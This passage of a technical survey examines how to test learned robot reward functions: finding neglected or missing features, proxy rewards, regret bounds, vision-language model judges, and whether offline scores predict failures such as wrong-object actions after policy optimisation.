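In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May 2026, Merker and colleagues look for underspecified features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A feature that the person attends to should vary little, and a neglected one should vary more. What counts as a large variance depends on the feature, so the researchers simulated demonstrators who optimised every possible subset of the features. This gave them two distributions of variance for each feature, one for when demonstrators optimised it and one for when they ignored it. The method then finds the most probable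 set of neglected features:

P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × Π P(variance of feature i | neglected or optimised).

For example, suppose the variance in laptop distance is three times as probable if the person neglected that feature than if they attended to it, and the variance in cup angle is ten times as probable if they attended to cup angle than if they neglected it. With equal prior probabilities, the chance that the person neglected only laptop distance is 3/4 × 10/11, or about 68%.

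Irrelevant features also vary a lot, because nobody has a reason to control them. To avoid questions about these features, Merker and colleagues ask GPT-5.2 whether ignoring each feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and drop the feature if the answer is no. *Masked IRL* uses a language model for a similar purpose.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm with four relevant features: distance from the laptop, height above the table, distance from a person and tilt of the cup. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more about whichever features the robot named. The score was again the normalised true reward of the top-ranked trajectories, this time the top 20. When the person had neglected one feature, naming features by variance beat naming them at random in all four cases. The method also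 did at least as well as the random baselines after the researchers added four distractors (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker) and used the language model to filter them.

Neglecting a feature doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. Demonstrations given without regard to the cup's height above the table already scored well, because attending to the other three features happened to keep the cup low.

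In the study with 12 people and a real arm, the reward improved only when the robot named the neglected feature. The robot always named the right one, so the study didn't test the detection step. The improvement also depended on the weighting scheme. Without it, the same demonstrations lowered the normalised reward by 0.017. With the scheme applied to every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

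In one condition, participants watched the robot carry out its faulty plan before they gave new demonstrations, and in their reports they often misidentified the feature causing the trouble. An engineer who shows people a bad trajectory and asks what is missing shouldn't rely on the first answer.

### Better questions about known features

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker et al., October 2026), the robot resolves the uncertainty by asking for preferences instead of more demonstrations. It first resets its beliefs about the neglected features and pushes the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero. GPT-5.2 judges each candidate feature ten times, and the more often it votes "irrelevant", the stronger the push.

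The robot then asks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative. If each plausible set of weights predicts the answer with certainty, the answer provides one bit of information when half of the sets rank trajectory A above B and half rank B above A, and no information when they all rank A higher. Most of the uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so the robot mostly asks about trajectories that differ in those features.

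Across 20 simulated configurations, this raised the score by 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain came after four questions in a scene where a robot carried a sharp utensil and the demonstrations had neglected both the distance from a person and whether the tip pointed at them. But when the method wrongly classified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started from a worse reward.

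In a study with 12 participants, both the adjusted starting beliefs and an instruction to focus on the neglected feature significantly improved the recovered reward after ten questions, and the two worked better together. Participants also reported less workload with the instruction, about 17 on a 100-point scale compared with 25 without it. The researchers again gave the robot the correct classification of the features, so the study measures how much a correct classification helps but not how likely a robot is to get one.

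In simulations with one neglected feature, the score peaked after a few focused questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. Telling people to focus on one feature could also hide a missing one. If the robot asks people to judge two trajectories only by distance from the laptop, they have no reason to object that one passes near a candle. An engineer who wants to find missing features should therefore include some questions without this instruction and let people explain their answers.

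### Features that matter only sometimes

A feature whose importance depends on context can look as if the person ignored it. Suppose the mug is full in five demonstrations and empty in the other five, all in the training layout. The person takes path b with a full mug, to avoid the laptop, and the shorter path a with an empty one. The number of steps over the laptop is 0 in five demonstrations and 2 in the other five, so its variance is 1.11. A test based on variance may wrongly indicate that the person wasn't paying attention to the laptop, although their choices were consistent. Grouping the demonstrations by whether the mug is full reduces the variance to zero in each group.

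As with the preference about open cups, the remedy is a new feature rather than more demonstrations. A calibrated feature adjusts the original one for the context before the weights apply. In the simplest case,

φ′(s, c) = g(c) φ(s),

where c is the context and g(c) is its effect on the feature's importance. Here g would be 1 for a full mug and 0 for an empty one. The weights can then stay the same across contexts, since the person's dislike of spilled coffee hasn't changed. The designer can choose g by hand or learn it from comparisons, but either way the robot must be able to sense whether the mug is full. If it can't, the missing feature is the contents of the mug, even though the symptom appeared in the laptop feature.

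### What else looks like a missing feature?

Low apparent rationality means that the whole model fits badly, and the features are only one part of that model. The simplest alternative explanation is noise, since a shaky hand lowers β even when the feature set is perfect.

The model of human choice can also be wrong. The formula assumes that people make random errors and are less likely to choose worse trajectories, but real errors can be systematic. Somebody may swing the arm wide out of habit or because the elbow joint is stiff. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that situational confidence can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person.

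The third possibility is that the robot has the wrong set of alternatives. The formula compares the demonstration with everything in that set. Suppose the robot adds a fifth path to the training layout, with a length of 5 and no steps over the laptop, but the path has a curve too tight for the person to steer the arm through. The person still demonstrates path b, which is now longer than one laptop-free path and shorter than another. Even with the correct features, {length, steps over laptop}, no weights can give path b a probability above 35%, whereas before the fifth path was added, some weights could bring it close to 100%.

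To help separate these explanations, the engineer can ask the person to repeat the demonstration several times in the same scene. The engineer can also replay the person's path next to the path that the recovered reward ranks highest, and ask the person which is better. The replays shouldn't reveal which path is the person's, since people may favour their own.

| Cause of the poor fit | Repeated demonstrations | Which path the person prefers |
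|---|---|---|
| Random error | Scattered | Usually the robot's |
| Habit or physical difficulty | Consistent | The robot's |
| An alternative that the person overlooked or couldn't perform | Consistent | The robot's, once they see it |
| Neglected feature | Scattered along that feature | Whichever does better on that feature |
| Missing feature | Consistent | Their own |

Repetition is a good way to rule out noise. If the person's choices were as random as the length-only robot infers, the chance of seeing path b ten times in a row would be about one in a million. When the person is consistent but prefers the robot's path, asking them to demonstrate it shows whether they can.

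The comparison would have been useful for the people who lowered the cup gradually towards the table. If they had seen the robot's sudden drop and preferred it, their demonstrations would have been poor examples of what they wanted. If they had preferred their own gradual descent, either the table feature would have had the wrong form or the set would have lacked a feature for smooth motion.

### When no alarm sounds

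These methods can fail to detect a missing feature. With the features {length, right side}, path b is the best path in the training layout under suitable weights, so β rises to its maximum and the robot gives no warning. The variance test does not detect the problem either, because each feature has the same value in every demonstration of b.

Even moving the laptop may not reveal the missing feature. Suppose the person demonstrates path b five times with the laptop on the right and path a five times with it on the left. If the penalty for the right side is exactly twice the penalty per unit of length, the two paths tie for the highest reward. As β grows, the model gives each of them a probability approaching 50%, which is the best fit any weights can achieve. The estimated β is therefore still at its maximum, and the robot infers that the person is careful and has no preference between a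 and b.

Sorting the demonstrations by layout shows that this is wrong. If each choice were a coin toss, the probability of this exact match between path and layout would be about 0.001. The match is evidence of a missing feature, in the same way as opposite preferences between trajectories with identical features. An engineer can check for such evidence by testing whether any recorded property of the scene predicts which of several supposedly equal paths people choose.

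When rewards are flexible, the absence of a warning sign is even weaker evidence that no feature is missing. As Bobu and colleagues point out, a large enough set of possible rewards will nearly always contain one that explains a given demonstration, so only varied data can rule out all the wrong ones. A feature can also be present and well taught but measure the wrong thing. In kitchen tests for *Asking Smarter Questions*, the stove feature was the distance to the centre of the cooktop. Merker and colleagues note that the arm could pass close to the stove's edge while that distance was still sizeable.

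When a detector flags no scenes, what an engineer can conclude depends on how many scenes were tested. If it flags none of 30 scenes chosen at random from those the robot will meet, then with 95% confidence it would flag fewer than about 10% of all scenes. If the detector catches only half of the scenes that involve a missing feature, up to about 19% of all scenes could still involve one.

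## What can stand in for the true reward?

Regret and reward distances are the most direct measures of a recovered reward, but both require the true reward. Preference accuracy and situational confidence use a person's answers or demonstrations instead. Researchers have proposed several other substitutes. Any substitute can reveal a missing feature only if it contains information that the feature set lacks.

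The table shows what each measure needs at test time, in addition to the data behind the recovered reward.

| Measure | True reward | Answers or demonstrations | Simulator or dynamics model | Policy optimisation | List of suspect features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy regret | Yes | No | Yes, or a real robot | Yes | No |
| Reward distance (EPIC, SRRD) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Reward distance (DARD, STARC) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
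| Held-out preference accuracy, Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shift between recorded and optimised behaviour | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual probe | No | One judgement per edit | Yes, or a real scene | No | Yes |
| Situational confidence | No | Yes | Yes | Of single trajectories | No |
| Distance from a proxy reward | Only to find the proxy's error | Many, to fit the proxy | Depends on the distance | No | No |
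| Agreement between rewards | No | Only to fit the rewards | Depends on the distance | No | No |
| Regret bound from a posterior | No | Demonstrations | Yes | For every sampled reward | No |
| Value alignment verification | Yes, or preferences | If nobody knows the true reward | Yes | Only with a known true reward | No |
| Questions about features | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless people answer freely |
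| Vision-language model as judge | No | A sample, to check the judge | No | No | Criteria for the prompt |

### A proxy fitted to more data

Gleave and colleagues suggest that the creators of a benchmark could train a proxy reward on a large human data set and compare other rewards with it. EPIC suits this purpose because it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third reward is never shorter than the direct distance. Therefore

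D(recovered, true) ≤ D(recovered, proxy) + ε,

where ε is an upper limit on the distance between the proxy and the true reward. If ε is 0.05 and the recovered reward is 0.10 from the proxy, it is at most 0.15 from the true reward.

In their version, someone makes a single, limited set of queries to a true reward that is resource-intensive to evaluate, then fits a proxy known to lie within ε of it. Nobody can measure ε this way from people's preferences alone. If the proxy lacks a feature the person cares about, ε may be large even when the proxy fits the data perfectly.

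The correlation distance between path returns also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the mug can serve as an example. Suppose a large set of comparisons from the training layout gives the proxy −(length) − 10(right side), and a smaller set gives the recovered reward −(length) − 8(right side). Over both layouts, these two rewards are 0.04 apart, but ε is 0.73 and the recovered reward is 0.72 from the true one. A researcher might miss this because the proxy predicts every answer in the training layout, and so assume that ε is close to 0 and conclude that the recovered reward is nearly perfect.

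More answers wouldn't solve this, because no reward that uses only {length, right side} can get closer than 0.60 to the true reward over both layouts. Anyone who used the proxy to choose between candidates would also pick the faulty reward over the true one, since the faulty reward is 0.04 from the proxy and the true reward is 0.73 from it.

A proxy built on the same features therefore tests only the weights. To test the feature set, the researcher can give the proxy richer inputs, such as the full state or camera images, and collect answers with the laptop in several places. The regression that finds the smallest distance a feature set can reach could then use the proxy in place of the true reward. But richer inputs also include more distractors, and distractors caused the failure in Tien and colleagues' Reacher experiments.

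### Do several rewards agree?

A researcher with no trusted reward can still train several rewards with different methods or data, measure the distances between them and look for clusters. Gleave and colleagues argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct, because several methods produced similar rewards. They add that closely inspecting one reward would give some assurance about the others in its cluster, since a small EPIC distance limits regret.

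The argument is sound if the rewards make independent errors. Suppose three rewards each have a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong only 2.7% of the time, and they form a cluster only if they are wrong in the same way. If the errors instead come from a feature that all three rewards lack, they are wrong together 30% of the time.

Four rewards that use the features {length, right side}, each fitted to a different sample of training comparisons, would form a tight cluster. A fifth reward that also includes steps over the laptop would be the outlier once the laptop moves, although it is the only correct one. Agreement between rewards with the same features shows that the data determine the weights, but not whether the features are adequate.

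Rewards with different features are a better test, and their disagreements are more useful than their agreement. The rewards −(length) − 10(right side) and −(length) − 5(steps over laptop) are identical on the training paths but 0.97 apart after the laptop moves. The researcher can then ask a person to choose between paths a and b in the scene with the moved laptop, and the choice shows which reward is wrong.

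### A regret bound from demonstrations

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate regret without knowing the true reward by averaging over possible true rewards. They start from the posterior, the probability of each set of weights given the demonstrations. They use the familiar model of an imperfect demonstrator with rationality β, but apply it to single actions instead of whole trajectories, and value each action by the best return that can follow it. The absolute values of the weights must sum to 1, because otherwise rescaling the reward could make the regret any size.

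The method then draws N sets of weights from the posterior. For each set wᵢ, it finds the best policy and computes how much the robot's policy π would lose by comparison:

Zᵢ = max J_wᵢ − J_wᵢ(π).

It sorts these losses from smallest to largest and reports the one in position

k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉,

where α is the share of the posterior that the bound should cover and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, k is 961. The 961st loss is then a bound that, with 95% confidence, holds for at least 95% of the posterior. The 95% confidence covers only the error from drawing a limited number of samples, and not the possibility that the whole model is wrong.

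On 200 random grid worlds with eight terrain features, the bound was at least as large as the true regret 98% of the time. An older bound by Syed and Schapire would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the new one with a single demonstration. The new bound was less reliable when β, the confidence placed in the demonstrator, was set too high. When 20% of the demonstrated steps were random, the bound often underestimated the regret at a β of 50 but was accurate for values from just above 1 to 10.

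Brown and Niekum also ranked three policies in a driving simulator after one demonstration of safe driving. The bound was 0.85 for a safe driver that preferred the right lane, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A simpler bound, based only on the largest difference in feature totals, ranked the safe driver worst because its lane choices differed most from the demonstration.

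The driving example also shows that the method can't detect bad behaviour that the reward features leave out. The simulator's state records whether the car is tailgating, but the six features cover only the car's lane and collisions. No sampled reward can penalise tailgating, so a car that follows others dangerously closely without hitting them could get a low bound.

More generally, suppose the true reward is w*·φ + ψ, with a residual ψ. The true regret is then

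w*·[μ(π*) − μ(π)] + [Ψ(π*) − Ψ(π)],

where Ψ is the expected total of ψ. The sampled rewards contain nothing that corresponds to the second bracket. The bound therefore requires the true reward to lie in the span of the features, which means that it must equal some weighted sum of them.

In the mug task, suppose the person demonstrates path b many times in the training layout and the robot's features are {length, right side}. Nearly all the posterior then lies on weights that make b the best path. Moving the laptop doesn't change any path's features, so these weights still favour b, and the regret bound for taking b in deployment is 0. The true regret is 12, with 2 from b's extra length and 10 from the laptop.

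The method tests whether the demonstrations determine the weights well enough for a given policy. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses bounds of this kind to judge whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations. If a feature is missing, the robot could stop asking for demonstrations too early.

Adding suspect features makes the bound more informative. If the designer adds "steps over the laptop" to the feature set, the demonstrations no longer determine whether the penalty belongs to the laptop or the right side. Some sampled rewards then penalize steps over the laptop, so the bound for path b in deployment rises above 0.

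### A driving test for robots

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a short test that shows whether a robot's optimal behaviour is also optimal for the person. Their main theorem assumes that the robot maximises a reward w′·φ and that the person's reward is a weighted sum of the same features φ.

If the tester knows the person's weights, they can compute the best action in each state. For each worse action, they subtract the expected feature totals that follow it from those that follow the best action. These differences form the rows of a matrix Δ, and the robot, with weights w′, passes if every entry of Δw′ is positive. Many rows are redundant because other rows imply the same constraints, and linear programming can remove the redundant ones. The tester can also ask the robot which of two trajectories it prefers, because each answer checks one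 inequality on its weights.

In one example, a robot should reach a goal on an island without entering the water. Two questions are enough to test it: whether it prefers reaching the goal to wandering on land, and whether it prefers land to water. In a driving simulation, one six-question test built from preferences instead of known weights classified every simulated robot correctly. A test built from real people's preferences in a pilot study was 72% accurate.

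For a mug-carrying robot with the features {length, steps over laptop}, two questions in the training layout are also enough.

| Question | Difference in features (length, steps) | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Is path b better than path c? | (−2, 0) | The robot penalises length |
| Is path b better than path a? | (2, −2) | It penalises a step over the laptop more than a unit of length |

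Any robot with these features that answers yes twice will also choose the correct path after the laptop moves. But a robot with different features and the reward −(length) − 10(right side) also answers yes twice, because it ranks the training paths correctly. It passes the test but carries the coffee over the laptop in deployment.

Asking whether path a is better than path b with the laptop on the left would catch this robot. But the feature difference for that question is (−2, −2), which is twice the first row of the table plus the second. If the robot has the assumed features, its answer follows from its answers to the other two questions, so the linear program removes this one. Removing such questions shortens the test, but it can also remove the question that would reveal a missing feature.

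Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. They defend it by pointing to methods that detect missing features and let people teach them to the robot, and they suggest that an approximate set of features may still produce a useful test. The features should be checked before the test is given, because the test checks only the weights. A tester who doubts the features should keep some redundant questions, especially those about scenes where objects have moved.

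They also prove that a two-query test can work without shared features, across all environments with the same states and true reward. But the tester must know the true reward, construct two special environments and see the robot's complete policy in each, so the result is hard to apply to a robot in someone's kitchen.

### Asking people which features matter

People can often say why they prefer something. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to compare two items, compare their individual features and describe which features mattered. They call the approach pragmatic because it also learns from what people leave out, assuming that an unmentioned feature didn't matter.

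This assumption lets the method generate extra training data. Suppose someone prefers an item with features (0, 1) to one with features (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature. The method swaps the second feature's values between the two items and adds the pair (0, 2) and (10, 1) with the same preference. With five unmentioned features, a single answer can give up to 31 extra pairs.

In one study, 36 people chose between mushrooms described by six features, such as colour and smell. The richer answers produced more accurate rewards than comparisons alone, especially when few features mattered. People who described the important features didn't take significantly longer than those who only made comparisons, but people who had to compare every feature without giving a description took significantly longer.

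The researchers gave participants reward functions to follow that contained only the six listed features, so the study couldn't reveal a missing one. As tested, the method helps a robot learn the weights and ignore irrelevant features, but it doesn't check whether the list is complete.

Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant can also produce false preferences when a feature is missing. Suppose a person prefers path b to path a because b avoids the laptop, and the robot has only {length, right side}. The person has mentioned neither feature, so the method treats both as irrelevant. One of its extra pairs swaps both values, so the preferred item has path a's features and the rejected item has path b's, which contradicts the person's original answer.

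If the engineer kept the same answer in the person's own words, it would directly test the feature set. In another experiment, on flight bookings, Peng and colleagues used GPT-4 to match people's descriptions to a fixed list of features. An engineer could add a "none of these" category and read every reason that falls into it. A reason such as "it went over the laptop" identifies the missing feature, which no reward distance or regret bound can do. But Merker and colleagues found that people don't always know their reasons.

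### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, can compare far more trajectories than a person has time for. It may also detect an object, such as a laptop, that the robot's features don't cover. How far its answers can replace a person's depends on how often the two agree, and recent measurements of that agreement vary a lot.

In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had eight such models choose between videos of simulated robots and compared the choices with the majority vote of three people on 200 pairs. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the models agreed with people on 78% to 87% of the pairs, averaging 82.9%. In a simulator matched to a real robot's workspace, agreement ranged from 88.5% to 93%. The paper reports an average of 91.9% here, but the eight listed figures average 90.9%. When the researchers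 swapped the order of the videos, the models kept the same preference 91.5% of the time.

These results probably overstate how well the models would judge subtle differences. In the matched simulator, three of the six robot policies succeeded more than half the time and the other three almost never did, which made many pairs easy to judge. *PRIMT* (2025) compared model labels with those of human experts and found that vision-language models were generally more accurate when the two trajectories looked more different. Two mug paths a few centimetres apart may look almost the same even if only one crosses the laptop.

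The model judges also had their own feature set. They described each video's smoothness, continuity, progress, and visible contact and effort, then compared the descriptions. The human raters followed the same protocol, so high agreement shows that the models applied it much as people did, but not that its criteria include everything a robot's owner would care about.

*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found weaker agreement between 29 existing judges and human ratings of 800 manipulation videos. The highest overall correlation was 0.63. GPT-5.5 reached 0.73 on whether the video followed the instruction, but only 0.49 on whether the motion was physically plausible. One judge gave credit for opening a refrigerator whose door stayed closed, and another reported a successful placement when the bottle had landed beside its target. A nine-billion-parameter judge that the researchers trained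 reached 0.72 overall. All 800 videos came from video generators and included faults such as extra hands, so the scores may not carry over to recordings of real robots.

*RoboReward* (2026) uses real recordings with labels checked by people, and reports that leading models have large performance gaps that vary between robots and scenes. A judge that works well on one robot arm therefore needs to be checked again on another. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) reports that Gemini-2.0-Flash chose the better of two images more than 70% of the time on every task, but the reference answers were pseudo labels rather than human labels.

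Model judges need to be checked against people even when they agree with each other. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) had three models rate robot videos and kept InternVL3.5-14B and Qwen3.6-27B because they agreed with each other more than either did with Qwen3.5-9B. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the rejected Qwen3.5-9B had an overall correlation of 0.40 with people, compared with 0.27 for a larger version of InternVL3.5. Those tests used different prompts and videos, so the choice may still have been right, but the two models' agreement doesn't show that it was.

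The judge's input also limits what it can detect. *Robometer* describes a judge that compares only the last frame of each trajectory. If all four mug paths end in the same place, this judge can't tell them apart. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) warns that images from a fixed position may lack the information needed to reproduce the true labels. For instance, a camera directly above the table may not show how high the mug is.

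It also matters how much the instructions tell the model. In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026), a model sees several candidate paths and rates each out of 100 for how well it satisfies a user's wishes about path style and distance from objects. This is close to the mug task, except that the user has already said what to avoid. If nobody mentions the laptop, the model has to infer that carrying coffee near it is a problem.

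A judge that sees the whole scene can test the feature set as well as the weights because, like a person, it can give opposite answers about trajectories with identical features. Random mistakes average out over many such pairs, but a judge that consistently overlooks the laptop will keep giving the same wrong answer. Its confidence is little help, since *DAPPER* (2025) notes that these models are often overconfident. To check whether the judge overlooks the laptop, the engineer can have a person label some pairs of similar-looking paths where only one crosses it, and report the judge's agreement with those labels separately.

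## Which measures predict failure once a policy is optimised?

A judge that agrees with people about recorded trajectories may still approve a reward that a robot learns to exploit. To find out whether any offline measure predicts this, researchers have to score several rewards, optimise a policy for each and compare the scores with what the policies do.

### What good evidence would look like

A convincing study would start with dozens of recovered rewards for one task. Some would lack a feature, some would include a spurious one, some would use a relevant quantity in the wrong form, and some would be sound. The researchers would record every offline score before training any policies, then train several policies for each reward with the same optimiser and measure true success.

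The results should include both the correlation between score and success and the performance of the worst policy trained on a reward with a good score. An engineer who uses a test to approve rewards needs the second result most. In Muslimani and colleagues' Lunar Lander study, for example, one reward with a fairly high Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) produced an agent that never landed on the pad.

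Recording the scores in advance prevents researchers from picking a measure because it happened to fit. With six rewards, a score unrelated to success has a 5% chance of showing a correlation stronger than 0.81 in either direction. Among 20 independent scores of this kind, the chance that at least one shows a correlation that strong is 64%.

The choice of rewards matters as much as their number. Here is an invented set of six.

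| Reward | Offline accuracy | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% |
| B | 55% | 0% |
| C | 60% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 90% |
| E | 93% | 80% |
| F | 96% | 70% |

The correlation over all six rewards is 0.96, but A, B and C are close to guessing, and nobody would deploy a robot with them. Among the three plausible candidates the correlation is −1, so an engineer who picks the most accurate reward gets the worst policy of the three.

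A narrow range of scores can make a useful measure look useless. Suppose accuracy and success have a correlation of 0.8 across a broad collection of rewards. If a researcher tests only rewards whose accuracies vary a quarter as much, with the same scatter around the trend, the expected correlation drops to 0.32.

### Smaller errors, better policies

One of the most direct tests from 2026, in *RoboReward*, supports using offline scores to predict policy performance. The paper fine-tuned a vision-language model to watch a whole episode and grade the robot's progress from 1 to 5. It took the original model and checkpoints from several stages of training, and measured the average absolute error of each version's grades on held-out simulated episodes from Robomimic. It then used each version to train policies to convergence on three Robomimic tasks. Accuracy and policy performance had a correlation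 of 0.83.

The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of versions, which the main text gives only as "multiple". With 10 independent points, a correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.96, and with 50 points the interval is 0.72 to 0.90. But the points aren't fully independent, because the same versions appear on all three tasks and successive versions from one training run resemble each other.

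The bigger limitation is that the collection includes an untrained model and half-trained ones. Like the invented table, it therefore contains some rewards that no engineer would use. The result is good evidence that a badly inaccurate reward model trains bad policies, but weaker evidence that held-out error can distinguish between two fully trained rewards with different faults.

The team also trained policies on a real WidowX arm, with two reward models and 20 test trials per task. RoboReward 8B, whose average error on the team's benchmark was 0.665 grades, led to 50% success at moving a toy monkey and 80% at opening a drawer. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, with an error of 0.906, led to 10% and 45%. Rewards from a person led to 75% and 90%. The reward model with the lower error led to higher success on both tasks, but with only two models, any score that favoured RoboReward would have predicted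 this.

*Robometer* provides a similar comparison on another arm. Its model ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts with a Kendall's tau of 0.64, against 0.50 for RoboReward 4B. On a single-stage task, policies trained with its model succeeded in 85% of trials, against 55% with RoboReward, both up from 20%. Again the model with the better offline score produced the better policy. But the researchers attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving the highest reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. An average over all attempts can't show which failures receive high rewards.

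### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

Luo and colleagues designed *CriticHack* to find this kind of fault. In the drawer task, opening the upper drawer instead of the middle one is a wrong-object failure. They held each reward model fixed and fine-tuned all 251.7 million parameters of a robot policy, using 5,040 episodes per training run. They then tested the starting policy and every trained policy from the same 512 starting conditions, and judged the outcomes from the simulator's state, which is not an input to the reward models.

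The starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The table gives the changes in percentage points with 95% intervals. "Completion" is a control that rewards the simulator's measure of how complete the task is.

| Reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
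| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Robometer's reward therefore caused 9.2 ± 3.8 points more wrong-object failures than the control. After three more runs with each reward, the estimate was 8.3 ± 3.3 points. The success rate rose steadily during training, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the extra failures.

The offline score had looked good too. Luo and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, known as the AUROC. For Robometer on the starting policy's attempts it was 0.850. Between successes and wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. Only 17% of the failures involved the wrong object, and Robometer easily recognised the rest, which mostly made little progress:

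0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

In a second layout, Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not, but its overall AUROC was still 0.813 because the other failures were easy to spot.

### A prediction from the starting policy

Luo and colleagues also found an offline measure that did predict the failures. Many training methods reward a policy but penalise it for moving far from where it started. If β sets the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this compromise gives each trajectory τ a probability

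π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy and r(τ) the reward. When β is large, so that the policy changes only a little, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward is above the average for all trajectories. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

On the drawer task, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. In a rough calculation where every attempt gets the average reward of its outcome and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. The trained policies reached 27% successes and 25% wrong-object failures. This β is only illustrative, so the sizes of the calculated increases mean little, but the calculation shows how both outcomes can become more common while the other failures become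 less common.

To check a candidate reward, the engineer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores all the attempts with that reward. If the wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace, training should make those failures more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, and a person could label that many by watching videos.

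The check's predictions were right in all nine studies with full fine-tuning, and Luo and colleagues had made seven of them before training. In a stacking task where the robot had to put a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer's reward raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

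A separate set of experiments compared two offline measures. The policy stayed fixed, and training only chose among 24 noise sequences that steer its behaviour. The first measure, which is tied to what the optimiser does with the reward, was the gap between the average reward for wrong-object failures and the overall average. On the drawer task with Robometer, this gap had a correlation of 0.80 with the change in those failures. The second measure was the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures, which measures how well the reward separates the two. Its correlation was 0.10, so it was nearly useless for predicting the change.

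The nine studies cover only two tasks and mostly one reward model, so they amount to fewer than nine independent tests. The check also works only if someone names the bad outcome and the starting policy produces it at least occasionally. Tien and colleagues' robot arm learned to spin far faster than it did in the recordings, so a check on those recordings would have had no examples of such fast spinning to score.

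The same reasoning applies to a weighted sum of features. Suppose the mug robot starts by choosing evenly among its four paths, and the reward is −(length) − 10(right side). Paths a to d score −14, −6, −8 and −17, an average of −11.25. With the laptop on the left, paths b and c cross it. They average −7, which is above the overall average, so the check predicts that optimisation will increase crossings. With the laptop on the right, paths a and d cross it. They average −15.5, which is below the overall average, so the check flags no problem. The check requires a label for paths that cross the laptop but not the true reward, and someone still has to move the laptop to test both positions.

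### Does ranking by TAC match ranking by return?

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that learns rewards from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The paper compares R4 with four other methods on simulated walking and running tasks. For three tasks, it reports both the TAC between the learned and true rewards and the true return of the resulting policies. The returns are averages over the last 100 episodes and five random seeds.

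| Method | Walker-walk: TAC | Walker-walk: return | Cheetah-run: TAC | Cheetah-run: return | Humanoid-stand: TAC | Humanoid-stand: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 | 0.63 | 537 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 | 0.15 | 6 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 | 0.16 | 5 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 | 0.35 | 30 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 | −0.01 | 5 |

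On Walker-walk the two rankings are identical. On Humanoid-stand they agree about the top two methods, and the other three hardly learned anything.

Cheetah-run is a real example of the problem in the invented table. The correlation between TAC and return is 0.67 over all five methods, but that depends entirely on RbRL, which did badly on both. Without RbRL the correlation is −0.99, and ranking the other four methods by TAC gives exactly the reverse of their ranking by return. The differences in return among QPA, SURF and PEBBLE are small compared with the variation between seeds, so their order could be chance. R4's lead in return is larger than that variation, and R4 had the lowest TAC of the four.

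This was an imperfect test of prediction, because the learned rewards kept changing while the policies trained, and Kharyal and colleagues computed TAC on trajectories from that training. If each method's score came from its own trajectories, the scores aren't strictly comparable, because a policy that learns to run well early produces many similar good runs, which are harder to rank than a mixture of running and falling. Still, the table doesn't support choosing among reasonable rewards by TAC alone.

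### What robotics researchers usually measure

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and finds that the usual evaluations measure something narrower than readers assume. Value-order correlation, a common score, measures whether a model's reward rises over time in videos of successful attempts. Another common test is whether a policy trained on the reward succeeds, but that also depends on the optimiser, the starting policy and the rest of the control system.

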